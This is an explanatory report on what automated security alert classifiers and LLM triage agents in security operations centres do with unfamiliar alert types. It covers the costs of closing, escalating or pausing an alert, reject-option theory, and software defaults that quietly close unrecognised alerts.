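# What automated security classifiers should do by default with unfamiliar alert types: close, escalate or pause

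## What happens when a security classifier meets a new kind of alert?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and investigates signs of attack. Its work usually begins with an *alert*, a notice from a security tool that some recorded activity may be an attack. The great majority of alerts are harmless, and they arrive faster than analysts can read them, so many SOCs leave the first decision to software. A trained classifier, or more recently a large language model agent, closes the alerts that look harmless and sends the others to a human analyst.

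A classifier learns from past alerts. The kinds of alerts it learned from, and how often each appeared, make up its *training distribution*. An alert unlike any of these is *out-of-distribution*, or unfamiliar. Unfamiliar alerts arrive regularly because companies keep changing their tools and attackers keep changing their methods. The software still does something with each one, and the action it takes when it has no adequate basis for a decision is its *default*, or fallback action.

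### From log record to triage

A company's staff might sign in to cloud services through IAM Identity Center, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product that logs sign-in events. According to AWS's *Username in sign-in CloudTrail events*, these records include the type of credential. The value is PASSWORD for an ordinary password. It is EMAIL_OTP when someone uses a one-time code sent by email to sign in for the first time to an account that software created with the CreateUser command.

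An alert starts as a log record. The company's SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from many sources and compares them with detection rules, which are sets of conditions on a record's fields. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) gives the example of a Linux rule that matches any audit record whose process title contains "sudo" or "su", two commands for acting as another user.

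Suppose the company enables a new cloud-login rule that raises an alert whenever the credential type is EMAIL_OTP. The rule can catch an intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials and creates an extra account to keep access after the theft is discovered, because the first sign-in to that account matches the rule. The first sign-in of every new employee whose account was set up by the HR software also matches. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) calls the employee's alert a *benign trigger*, meaning that the rule has matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that environment, and an analyst can dismiss the alert only after checking local context.

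An *alert type* is the rule, detector or behaviour that an alert reports. Monday's rule creates a new type, and each matching sign-in is one occurrence of it.

*Triage* is the first decision on an alert, and it determines whether anyone investigates further. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe manual triage from their own time as entry-level analysts in a university security operations center (SOC). The analyst claims an alert from the queue, reads its addresses, times and event type, looks up the reputation of the addresses and domains, and writes down the findings. The analyst then closes the alert as a false positive or passes it to a more experienced colleague with wider access to internal systems. The researchers took between nine and eighteen minutes to triage each of eight real tickets.

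Few organisations can spend that long on every alert. *Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) studied a company that monitors hundreds of client networks. The company's rules produced more than 62 million alerts, mostly between 2009 and 2018, and analysts judged that 1.2% of them merited closer investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites a more recent measurement in one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh and Fevzi, 2025) adds limited resources and a shortage of expert knowledge to the reasons for automating.

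### How software takes the decision

The survey by Ndichu and colleagues divides automation into four stages: filtering alerts before analysts see them, ranking those that remain, grouping related alerts into incidents, and using language models to help analysts. Filtering matters most here because a filter can remove an alert that no person has looked at. The filter either passes or suppresses each alert. Designers commonly train it on analysts' earlier triage decisions, with inputs such as the alert's type, severity, source and timing, the importance of the machine involved, and how analysts have usually handled similar alerts. That last input is empty for the cloud-login rule on Monday morning.

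Most security classifiers give each alert a score and compare it with a threshold. In *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026), the software turns an alert into a list of numbers, from which a model computes the score. The more the alert resembles the important alerts in the training data, the higher its score. Alerts that score at or above the threshold go forward for review, and the rest do not. Ndichu and Ozawa set the threshold using harmless alerts from a calibration period, choosing the lowest value that would flag at most one in a thousand of them. On their largest dataset, the threshold was about 0.302.

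Under this rule, every alert gets a score and every score falls on one side of the threshold, so no result can mean "I have no basis for an answer". The threshold is also based on alerts from before any new type appeared, so it carries no information about how that type should score.

A language-model agent reads the alert, searches the SIEM for surrounding activity, and then recommends closing or escalating, rather than scoring a fixed list of inputs. Since September 2026, vendors have also offered models that return a yes or no with a probability within a few hundred milliseconds. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) calls these decision models. They can serve as a fast first stage in front of a slower model or a person.

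It is harder to establish which alerts are unfamiliar to a general-purpose model. A company can check whether its own classifier's training data included EMAIL_OTP alerts, but it can't do so for a hosted model whose training data is undisclosed. Kisielewicz and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in interpreting their own tests. A broadly trained model may also know a good deal about cloud accounts but have no information on whether this company's personnel software creates them.

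### New types and new occurrences

Almost every alert is new in some way. The time is new, and often the address or user is too. If the classifier has learned from thousands of alerts about repeated password failures, another one about an employee who joined last week still belongs to a known type, so past decisions on that type are relevant. The first EMAIL_OTP alert belongs to a new type, so there are no past decisions on its type to use.

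Unfamiliarity also doesn't show whether an alert is dangerous. The first EMAIL_OTP alert is equally unfamiliar whether it comes from the new employee or the intruder. Ndichu and colleagues make the same point about anomaly detectors, which look for departures from normal patterns without using labels. These detectors flag structurally unusual events but cannot distinguish a novel harmless event from a novel threat. A method that recognises unfamiliar alerts therefore identifies where the classifier's answer lacks support, but not what the right answer is.

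### Where unfamiliar alerts come from

The most obvious source of unfamiliar alert types is new detection rules. The combined ruleset that Vermeer and colleagues examined held 130,000 rules and kept growing. The monitoring company tried out many of its own rules in a test environment first but put purchased rules straight into production, so a classifier can receive alert types that nobody in the SOC wrote or tested. Old rules can also produce unfamiliar types, because the vast majority of the rules in that study never raised an alert, and when such a rule fires for the first time, the resulting type is new to the classifier.

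A rule can also change while keeping its name. Long and Evans traced 6,859 rule histories in two public collections, Sigma and Splunk Security Content, and found that about 56% of the rules had their detection logic revised at least once. Half of the revised rules in Sigma had their first such change within 61 days, and half of those in Splunk's collection had theirs within 147 days. Vermeer and colleagues found that about 23% of network rules had their detection capability updated while in use. At either rate, a familiar rule name is weak evidence that the activity is familiar.

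When a company connects a new security product, a family of new alert types arrives at once, since each layer of tools generates its own stream of alerts. The product may use its own severity scale and field names, in which case even inputs that exist for every alert change meaning.

Changes to log formats are less visible, because the rule and the activity stay the same. AWS (2024) announced in December that from 14 July 2025 IAM Identity Center would stop writing two fields, userName and principalId, into the part of the record that identifies the user. AWS directs customers to replacement fields and tells them to accept two values for the user's identity type (*CloudTrail use cases for IAM Identity Center*). Sumo Logic, a SIEM vendor, revised its parsers, the programs that split records into fields, and asked customers to update their own detection rules before the deadline (*AWS CloudTrail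 Updates (Apps)*, 2025). From 14 July, a classifier that relied on userName would find it blank, even for an ordinary sign-in.

Firms that run security monitoring for others face a similar problem when they take on a new customer. Banstola and colleagues note that each SOC has its own procedures, workflows and tools. A rule that nearly always signals trouble at one client may fire every night at another because of a backup program. The classifier's training data then includes the alert type, but not how often it fires at the new client or what usually causes it there.

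Finally, attackers invent new techniques. Kisielewicz and colleagues study attack families that the first-stage model was never trained on or adjusted for, and report that trained detectors can confidently classify such attacks as benign. Their experiments use individual web requests, so the rates do not apply directly to SOC alerts. A new technique also does not always produce a new alert type. It may trigger an old rule that analysts have learned to treat as noise, and checking the rule's identifier would then reveal nothing unusual.

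Ndichu and Ozawa give a rare measurement of how common new alert types can be. They trained a classifier on the early part of a set of network alerts and ran it on the later part. The training period contained 361 distinct signature identifiers, each naming one detection rule. The later period contained 695, of which 392 had not occurred in training. These new identifiers accounted for 7,658 of the 16,077 important alerts in the later period. The unchanged model sent forward for review 52.5% of important alerts with identifiers from the training period and 18.1% of those with new identifiers.

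"Important" is the dataset's own label and does not mean a confirmed attack, and the comparison does not establish that the unfamiliar identifier caused the misses. The researchers also used a 10% sample, which can leave rare signatures out of the training period by chance. Still, the split shows how an average can mislead. The model sent forward 36.1% of all important alerts but fewer than one in five of the unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a system's overall *false-negative rate*, the share of attack alerts it wrongly closes, can be much lower than its rate for new types.

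### Closing, escalating and pausing

*Closing* an alert means marking it as harmless, after which it may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. *Escalating* means sending it to a human analyst. *Pausing* means keeping the alert open and withholding the automated decision until more evidence or a person is available. Closing can hide an attack, escalating takes up analysts' time, and pausing can delay the response to an attack that may be under way. Studies use these terms differently. In the web-traffic pipeline of Kisielewicz and colleagues, an escalated request may go to a slower model, whereas escalation in a SOC usually means review by a person.

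People use the word "pause" for three different measures. The narrowest is to hold a single alert. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2025) describes a language-model workflow with four possible results, which are malicious, benign, uncertain, and in need of further investigation. The last of these sends the alert back for another round of log searches. The researchers capped the process at two rounds and noted that a longer one would need a proper stopping condition. For an EMAIL_OTP alert, a hold might last until the software has checked the personnel system to see whether the account belongs to a new employee. A hold with no time limit is risky because an alert nobody returns to gets no more attention than a closed one.

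A team can also suspend automation for a whole alert type. The company would switch off automatic closing for every EMAIL_OTP alert until analysts had judged enough of them to retrain or test the classifier, while other types continued as before. The team should arrange this when the rule goes live. Analysts could collect those first judgements during a trial period like the one Vermeer and colleagues describe for in-house rules, but purchased rules that go directly into production have no trial period.

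A *response* is an action on the systems themselves, such as isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account, and withholding one is different from withholding a verdict. In one case that Banstola and colleagues present, their agent concluded that a computer was probably compromised and recommended containing it, but left the decision to an analyst. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a prototype triage agent with read-only permissions, which its developers tried on only six synthetic alerts. It could not isolate a machine, but it could still return the verdict "close", and did so for a suspicious-looking program that turned out to belong to a software-building system. A ban on automatic responses guards against the disruption that a false alarm can cause, but it doesn't stop the software from closing an alert about a real attack.

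### Chosen and unchosen defaults

Some designers deliberately choose how a classifier handles unfamiliar alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that estimate their own uncertainty, suppress an alert only when confidence is high, and send uncertain cases to analysts. A team could adopt a simpler policy and escalate every alert whose rule identifier does not appear in the training data.

Other defaults are side effects of the code. The classifier that Ndichu and Ozawa tested represents signature identifiers by *one-hot encoding*, in which each identifier from the training period has its own column, holding a 1 if the alert carries that identifier and a 0 if not. An alert with a new identifier gets a 0 in every column. The model then computes a score from the remaining inputs (the alert count, the protocol and two port numbers) and compares it with the usual threshold. The program has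 no instruction to close unfamiliar alerts. Some score high enough to go forward, as the 18.1% shows, but this depends on inputs that have little to do with the new rule.

Suppose the company's classifier works the same way and has a threshold of 0.30. The first EMAIL_OTP alert arrives on Monday at ten o'clock, with zeros for its type, a moderate severity and an ordinary time of day. It scores 0.08, so the software closes it. If the intruder's alert has the same values in those fields, it gets the same score and the software closes it too.

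## What does it cost to close, escalate or pause an unfamiliar alert?

Closing Monday's EMAIL_OTP alert did no harm if the new employee triggered it, but left a hostile account in use if the intruder did. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that investigate security incidents, notes more generally that a missed attacker may copy data or move to other machines, whereas a false alarm wastes time but does no direct harm. Whether this difference in harm justifies a review depends on how likely an attack is.

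### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is an attack, *L* the loss from a missed attack and *c* the cost of a review. Closing the alert has an expected loss of *pL*. Escalating it costs *c* whether or not it is an attack, assuming the analyst would recognise one. Closing is therefore cheaper only when *p* is less than *c/L*.

In a hypothetical case where a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $100,000, the break-even probability of an attack is 20/100,000, or 1 in 5,000. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, closing the alert loses $100 on average, five times the cost of the review.

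Analysts sometimes miss attacks too. *SIR-Bench* puts the detection rate of experienced second-line analysts at about 85–90%. If analysts catch a share *r* of attacks, a review saves only *prL*, and the break-even rises to *c/(rL)*. At 85%, it rises only slightly, to 1 in 4,250. The guess at *L* matters much more, since a loss of $1 million would move the break-even to 1 in 50,000.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) counts the cost of a review only when the alert proves harmless. This gives a slightly different threshold, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed attack. With the figures above it is 1 in 5,001, so the difference hardly matters when attacks are expensive. Under this formula, an ordinary threshold of 0.5 implies that a missed attack costs no more than a wasted review. Chowdhury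 and Tanvir assume that a miss costs ten times as much, which gives a threshold of about 0.09. In simulations of analysts' decisions on a public network traffic dataset, they report that cost-based thresholds reduced the cost-weighted loss by orders of magnitude. Some of that gain comes from using the same ten-to-one ratio to set the threshold and to score the result.

### Chow's reject rule

The close-or-review choice is a special case of a rule that C. K. Chow worked out for pattern recognition. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and can reject a smudged one, leaving it for a person to identify. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for when to reject and shows how the error rate and the rejection rate depend on each other.

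If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal *d*, then giving the most probable answer has an expected loss of 1 − *m*, where *m* is the probability that it is right. The machine should answer when 1 − *m* is less than *d* and refuse otherwise. Lowering *d* leads to more refusals and fewer errors.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. Applied to alerts, the classifier answers "attack" when *p* is above 1 − *d*, answers "harmless" when *p* is below *d*, and refuses to answer in between. With *d* at 0.2, it refuses whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. If costs are measured in units of *L*, *d* equals *c/L*, which is the break-even probability, and the classifier closes an alert only when *p* is below 1 in 5,000.

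The upper limit matters only if software may declare an attack on its own. A wrong declaration might isolate a healthy machine, which usually does much less harm than a missed attack, so each kind of error needs its own weight and its own limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods for choosing the two limits from a classifier's measured error rates, and proposes one that also caps the share of cases in each class that the classifier can decline to decide.

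### What a pause buys

In Chow's model, a classifier that refuses to decide hands the case over and incurs a fixed penalty. Pausing instead gives the classifier time to gather evidence first, but an attacker can use that time too.

Pausing adds three more invented figures: a one-hour pause costs $0.10 in computing, allows $2,000 of extra damage if the alert is an attack, and correctly settles 80% of harmless alerts. An analyst then reviews the remaining harmless alerts and all the attacks. The expected cost per alert is $0.10 for the pause, $2,000 × *p* for the delay, and $20 times the chance that the alert still needs a review, or about $4.10 + $2,016 × *p* in total.

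| Probability of attack | Close | Escalate | Pause for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.00 | $20.00 | $4.12 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $4.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100.00 | $20.00 | $6.12 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,000.00 | $20.00 | $24.26 |

The pause is better than closing when *p* is above about 1 in 24,000, and better than immediate escalation when *p* is below about 0.8%. Without the pause, closing would make sense whenever *p* is below 1 in 5,000.

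These results hold only if the check never mistakes an attack for a harmless event. If it misses one attack in twenty, the limit for pausing falls from 0.8% to about 0.23%.

They also depend on how long the hold lasts. *SherAgent* (2026) includes an analysis of 596 alerts from a working SOC. Most of the attacks ended within four hours, but a few lasted more than a day, and the longest up to a month. A one-hour hold would cover a quarter of a four-hour attack, and an overnight hold would cover all of it. If the delay added $50,000 of damage rather than $2,000, pausing would cost less than escalating only if the chance of a real attack were below about 1 in 3,100.

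Many checks take far less than an hour. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that query logs and user records before giving a verdict, and they took a median of about two and a half minutes per alert. But a fast check only helps if the evidence already exists. If the personnel system receives new employees' records only at the end of the day, more computing won't resolve the EMAIL_OTP alert at ten in the morning.

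### The probability nobody knows

Each of these limits assumes that *p* is known. A team would normally estimate *p* from the share of past alerts of the same type that turned out to be attacks, but a new type has no past alerts.

The rate of true attacks among other alerts is a poor guide to the rate for a new type. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) also cites one SOC where 0.01% of alerts were true attacks. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors companies' AI agents for security problems. Analysts judged 34% of the cases in its review queue to be true positives and another 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by the company's own security testers. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) used 74,909 alerts with analysts' verdicts, and 50.3% of them were threats.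 The highest of these rates is about 5,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from differences in how heavily software had filtered the alerts before anyone counted them, and the three sources define a true alert differently. Even so, a new type could fall anywhere in that range.

An overall average can hide a new alert type's risk here, as it does in a false-negative rate. If 0.01% of alerts are real attacks, closing every alert would lose an average of $10 per alert under the invented costs, while reviewing every alert would cost $20 per alert. Tsegai and colleagues note that a system that dismisses everything creates no work for analysts but misses every attack. They judge closures by negative predictive value, the share of closed alerts that are harmless. The break-even point in the example corresponds to a value of 99.98%, and closing every alert in that SOC would give 99.99%.

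The classifier's score does not provide the missing probability either. If Monday's score of 0.08 were a true probability of attack, closing the alert would carry an expected loss of $8,000. Engineers can turn scores into probabilities by *calibration*, which adjusts them until about 8% of past alerts with an adjusted score of 0.08 were attacks, but those past alerts include none of the new type. Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrate their scores and add a safeguard that escalates uncertain cases, but they define high uncertainty as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55. Their system would close an unfamiliar alert at 0.08, because it counts as low uncertainty and falls just under their threshold of 0.09 for sending alerts to an analyst. The safeguard never changes a decision at that threshold, because every alert in the uncertain range is already above it.

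Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this on satellite-type sensor images. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes that the rule does not need the exact probability, only whether it is above the limit. With a limit of 0.8, true values of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

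This concession helps less than it might for security alerts because the limit is so low. Suppose that alerts of one type are independent and all have the same probability of being an attack. To be 95% confident that this probability is below 1 in 5,000, a team would need to see about 15,000 consecutive harmless alerts. It would need only about 380 to be equally confident that the probability is below 0.8%, where pausing is better than escalating. At $20 each, those 380 reviews would cost $7,600. Reviews also help the team judge later alerts of the same type, so the first few can be worth paying for even when the alerts are probably harmless.

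### When reviews compete for time

Pricing every review at $20 assumes that a SOC can always buy another one. Suppose the cloud-login rule fires 5,000 times in its first week because the company is moving its staff to new accounts, and each alert takes eight minutes to review. The reviews would take 667 analyst-hours, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work for one person, and at $20 each would cost $100,000, the same as one missed attack.

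Eight minutes is also less than the university analysts needed for any ticket, and *SherAgent* reports that a high-severity alert takes 10 to 20 minutes.

A team of ten cannot add 667 hours of analyst time at short notice, so the time comes out of other investigations. Reviewing an EMAIL_OTP alert then costs whatever loss the displaced review would have prevented. If analysts would otherwise have reviewed alerts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, each displaced review gives up $100 of expected savings. If an EMAIL_OTP alert takes the same time to review and carries the same possible loss, it must also have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack to justify displacing one of those reviews. The claim that a false alarm does no direct harm overlooks this loss. Ghifiardi and Rachman start instead from the concern that needless escalations delay serious cases.

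They model triage with a limit on the share of escalated alerts that prove harmless, which at its strictest is 10%, or one harmless alert for every nine threats. At the break-even of 1 in 5,000, a SOC would accept 4,999 harmless alerts for one attack. Under the 10% limit, it could escalate only a handful of unfamiliar alerts unless most of them were real threats.

The limit protects analysts' time but doesn't account for alerts left out of the queue. One of Ghifiardi and Rachman's models selected about 11,000 alerts, all of them threats, but missed about 26,000 of the 37,205 threats in the test data. Grouping the 5,000 sign-ins into one case would ease the pressure on analysts, but an attacker could add to it by triggering the rule on purpose.

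### Volume, false alarms and fatigue

An invented burst of 5,000 alerts is small compared with real alert volumes. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,060 alerts from six rules in one company's network during a week that included a simulated attack. At eight minutes each, reviewing those alerts would take about 50 full-time analysts that week, and the tool that raised them was one of several in use. The SOC that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day.

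Estimates of how many alerts are false vary with the method and with the definition of a false alarm. Wei and colleagues quote a rate approaching 99%, from a qualitative study of analysts' views by AlAhmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), and a rate of 40–45%, from industry reports. Neither rate comes from counting one SOC's alerts. In the SOC with 0.01% true attacks, 49% of alerts were benign triggers, like the new employee's sign-in. Leaving these out of the false alarms would give a far lower rate from the same data.

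Uetz and colleagues describe *alert fatigue* as the tendency of analysts who face too many false alerts to miss real attacks. There is little direct evidence of this in security. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for testing analysts, cites research in which rare true events and frequent false alarms reduced people's performance, and notes that few quantitative experiments had tested security analysts. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared people judging simulated alarms, of which either 50% or 86% were false. Even at 86%, about one alarm in seven was a real attack, far more than one in 10,000, so the experiment doesn't show how well analysts stay attentive at real alert volumes.

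Roden, Layman and colleagues take a more relaxed view in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), suggesting that analysts grow comfortable with high false-alarm rates because the false alarms teach them what normal activity looks like. The suggestion rests partly on personal experience, and it fits familiar rules better than new ones, because analysts have not yet learned what normal looks like for a new rule.

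The best-known case is the 2013 theft of payment-card data from Target, an American retailer. Security tools raised alerts during the intrusion, but the company did not act on them in time. Wei and colleagues use the breach to illustrate how a critical warning can get lost in noise. One breach cannot prove that the volume of alerts caused the inaction, and automatic closing was not the failure. But the case suggests that escalation is not safe in itself, since an alert that reaches people does nothing until somebody acts on it.

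### Wrong closures are silent

When software escalates a harmless alert, an analyst opens it, finds nothing and marks it as harmless. If this happens fifty times in a morning, someone will complain and adjust the rule or the threshold. If the software closes an alert about a real attack, no analyst reviews it. The SOC learns of the mistake only if it detects the attack some other way and traces it back to the closed alert, which can take months. Wei and colleagues cite a 2025 IBM report that puts the time to identify and contain a breach at 241 days. This is a vendor's figure, but it gives a sense of how late the SOC can learn of a mistake.

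Training makes the difference worse. Ghifiardi and Rachman note that alerts are labeled only after an analyst reviews them. A classifier that closes every EMAIL_OTP alert therefore gets no labels for them, and if the team counts closed alerts as harmless when retraining, the classifier will learn its own mistakes as correct answers.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran measured a similar imbalance in detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers can add an *exclusion*, a condition under which it raises no alert. For example, a maintainer added a standard Windows program to the exclusions in a rule meant to catch programs that steal passwords from a computer's memory, and changed nothing else in the file. Over nine years of the public Sigma rule collection, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in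 force after three years.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers did not revisit exclusions sooner when a rule was the only one covering some attack technique, as one might expect if they were weighing the risk. Of 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 remained in place. The researchers' explanation is that people usually review a rule because it has fired, and an exclusion stops it from firing.

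The study measured edits to a shared collection, not closures inside a SOC, and it did not test the explanation directly. Only one author checked the sample used to validate the counting method. Still, the same mechanism applies even more strongly to automatic closing, because an exclusion at least leaves a written line that someone can find and question.

If five of the 5,000 sign-ins in the earlier example are attacks, escalating all 5,000 costs $100,000 and produces 4,995 false alarms. The team sees both, so its manager has good reason to ask for fewer escalations. Closing all 5,000 carries an expected loss of $500,000, but that loss doesn't appear in the week's report, which shows an empty queue.

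## How can a trained classifier end up closing alerts it does not recognise?

A classifier can close unfamiliar alerts even when no rule covers them. The causes are ordinary parts of the software, such as the formula that turns scores into probabilities, the mix of labels in the training data, and the value that fills an empty field.

### Dividing probability among known classes

Suppose a classifier has three classes: harmless activity, password guessing and malware. It computes a raw score for each class, and the *softmax* formula turns these scores into probabilities:

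*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / (exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + exp(*f*₃))

Here *f*ₖ is the raw score for class *k*, and exp(*f*ₖ) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *f*ₖ. The three probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

If an alert has raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, its probabilities are 93.6% for harmless activity, 4.7% for password guessing and 1.7% for malware. An alert that fits all three classes badly, with raw scores of −5, −8 and −9, gets exactly the same probabilities, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The probabilities therefore don't show that all three scores were low.

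With two classes, the formula reduces to the logistic function, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. The documentation for *HistGradientBoostingClassifier*, in the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this function for two classes and softmax for more. Some systems allow another result. DeepCASE, for example, can leave an alert unscored.

A classifier forced to choose between two classes could still return 50% for an alert unlike anything in its training data, and the company's threshold of 0.30 would then send the alert to an analyst. The alert gets closed when the classifier instead returns a high probability that it is harmless.

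### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, do this. Units in a ReLU network pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero, so the network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw score is a linear function of the input.

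Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a growing factor eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, where each raw score changes at a constant rate. If the "harmless" score rises by 3 per step and the "attack" score by 1, both starting from zero, the gap is 2 after one step, 6 after three and 10 after five. The probability of "harmless" rises from 88% to 99.8% and then to 99.995%. The network becomes more confident as the input moves further from the training data.

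The theorem holds for almost any starting input, provided that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the same region. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. A count of bytes sent comes close to meeting this requirement, but a yes-or-no field does not. The theorem doesn't determine which class gets the high confidence, so an extreme alert might get 99.9% for "attack".

Hein and colleagues tested the effect on images, whose pixel values have fixed limits. They trained one network on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs of the same kinds and 80.0% on pictures of house numbers. A confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the new photographs would also have accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

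Confidence worked better as a warning for a network trained on handwritten digits. The equivalent cut-off would have accepted only 0.3% of greyscale photographs, but 37.4% of handwritten letters, which look more like digits. The result for letters is more worrying for a SOC, because a new alert type from an existing product usually shares most of its fields with older types.

Hein and colleagues note that neither a reject option nor rescaling the probabilities after training can catch these inputs. Chow's reject rule misses them because it refuses to answer only when the highest probability is low. They had more success training the network to be unsure about images of random noise. In the photograph network, this cut average confidence on house numbers to 26.3%, but left it at 76.4% on photographs of other kinds of object.

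This overconfidence depends on the type of model. In a *radial basis function* network, the scores depend on the distance to training examples and fade to zero far away, so the probabilities approach an even split. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether there were more than 100 failed logins. If that is the highest cut-off, 101 failures and a million get the same score. The theorem doesn't apply to trees, but an unfamiliar alert still gets the score of whichever training cases ended up in the same branch.

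### Why the answer tends to be "harmless"

Training labels strongly influence how a classifier labels an unfamiliar alert. Most alerts are harmless and classifiers commonly learn from analysts' past decisions, so most training examples are alerts that analysts dismissed.

A simple classifier adds a constant to a weighted sum of the inputs, then uses the logistic function to turn the total into a probability of attack. If 1,000 of its 100,000 training alerts were attacks, and a new alert's inputs provide no evidence either way, only the constant is left. That constant is about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. The first EMAIL_OTP alert has zeros in all the columns for alert type, so its type adds nothing to the sum. Unless another input raises the score, the software closes the alert.

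Engineers can change this tilt with scikit-learn's "balanced" setting, which weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. In the example, each attack would count 50 times and each harmless alert about half a time, so the estimated chance of an attack, without any evidence, would move from 1% to about 50%. The default setting weights every alert equally, and it can determine what happens to unfamiliar alerts even though the engineer who left it unchanged may never have thought about them.

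Some tree software favours the larger group more directly. *Missing Values*, a documentation page for the machine-learning platform H2O, explains that its boosted trees treat a category absent from the training data as a missing value. If the training data had no missing values, the case follows the branch that most training cases took. scikit-learn uses the same rule for missing values. If a test sent 9,900 training alerts left, of which 1% were attacks, and 100 right, of which half were attacks, an alert with a new category would go left under this rule.

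A contributor objected to this rule in a GitHub discussion, *BUG(?) Missing-values in RandomForest only during inference time*. The contributor argued that with 1,000 training cases in one class and 10 in the other, a missing value pushes the prediction towards the larger class when it should carry no information. The contributor proposed picking a branch at random, in proportion to the number of training cases in each. In the example above, that would still send 99% of the new alerts left. Participants also considered raising an error or a warning when missing values first appear after training, and one replied that no strategy was right or wrong in general. That position is reasonable for a general-purpose library, because its developers cannot know how much harm each mistake will do to its users.

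By default, scikit-learn's one-hot encoder stops with an error when given a new category. scikit-learn-contrib's *How category_encoders differs from scikit-learn* explains that the category_encoders package accepts new categories by default. A programmer who switches from scikit-learn's encoder to category_encoders can therefore get an ordinary-looking score for an unfamiliar alert type instead of an error.

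### When a failed check counts as a clean one

Triage software often consults other services before it decides. VirusTotal, for example, checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines. According to its *Alerts AnalysisStats*, it returns separate counts for engines that judged an item malicious, found nothing, failed, timed out or did not support that type of item.

Suppose that 45 of 70 engines time out, 20 do not support the file type and five find nothing. A rule that closes alerts with zero malicious verdicts would close this one based on only five engines' results. In VirusTotal's *analyses object*, an engine's result can also be null, an empty value, when no verdict is available. Many programming languages treat an empty value as false in a yes-or-no test, so "no verdict" gives the same result as "not malicious". Language-model agents face a similar ambiguity when a log search returns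 nothing.

The wording of the threshold rule can also determine whether an alert is closed when scoring fails. "Close below 0.30, otherwise escalate" and "escalate at 0.30 or above, otherwise close" give the same result for any numeric score. But if the scoring step fails and returns NaN ("not a number"), both comparisons with 0.30 are false, so the first rule escalates the alert and the second closes it.

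MITRE, a research organisation that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the term *failing open* for a design that falls back to a less secure state after an error. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* entry describes a recent access-control case in which versions of the agent software OpenClaw before 2026.3.11 treated local passwords they could not retrieve as unset, and could fall back to remote ones. The alert rules above likewise treat what they cannot read as absent. This shows how easily SOC software can fail open, but not how often it does.

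### Missing history in Sophos's AACT

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), published by the security company Sophos, describes software that learns from analysts' decisions across the many client networks Sophos monitors. AACT predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, and closes the alert if the predicted probability falls below a chosen threshold. Over six months of live use, it closed 61% of alerts, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

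AACT uses boosted trees and represents an alert's category by its investigation rate rather than by a separate column for each category. This rate is the number of alerts in the category that analysts added to an investigation divided by the number they resolved. AACT calculates it over the past 1, 7 and 30 days, both for the client concerned and across all clients. The client's own rate influenced the model's predictions more than any other input.

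If analysts have resolved no alerts in a category, the rate is zero divided by zero, and AACT sets it to 0. A category in which analysts reviewed 400 alerts without opening an investigation also has a rate of 0, so the model can't distinguish the two categories by this rate alone.

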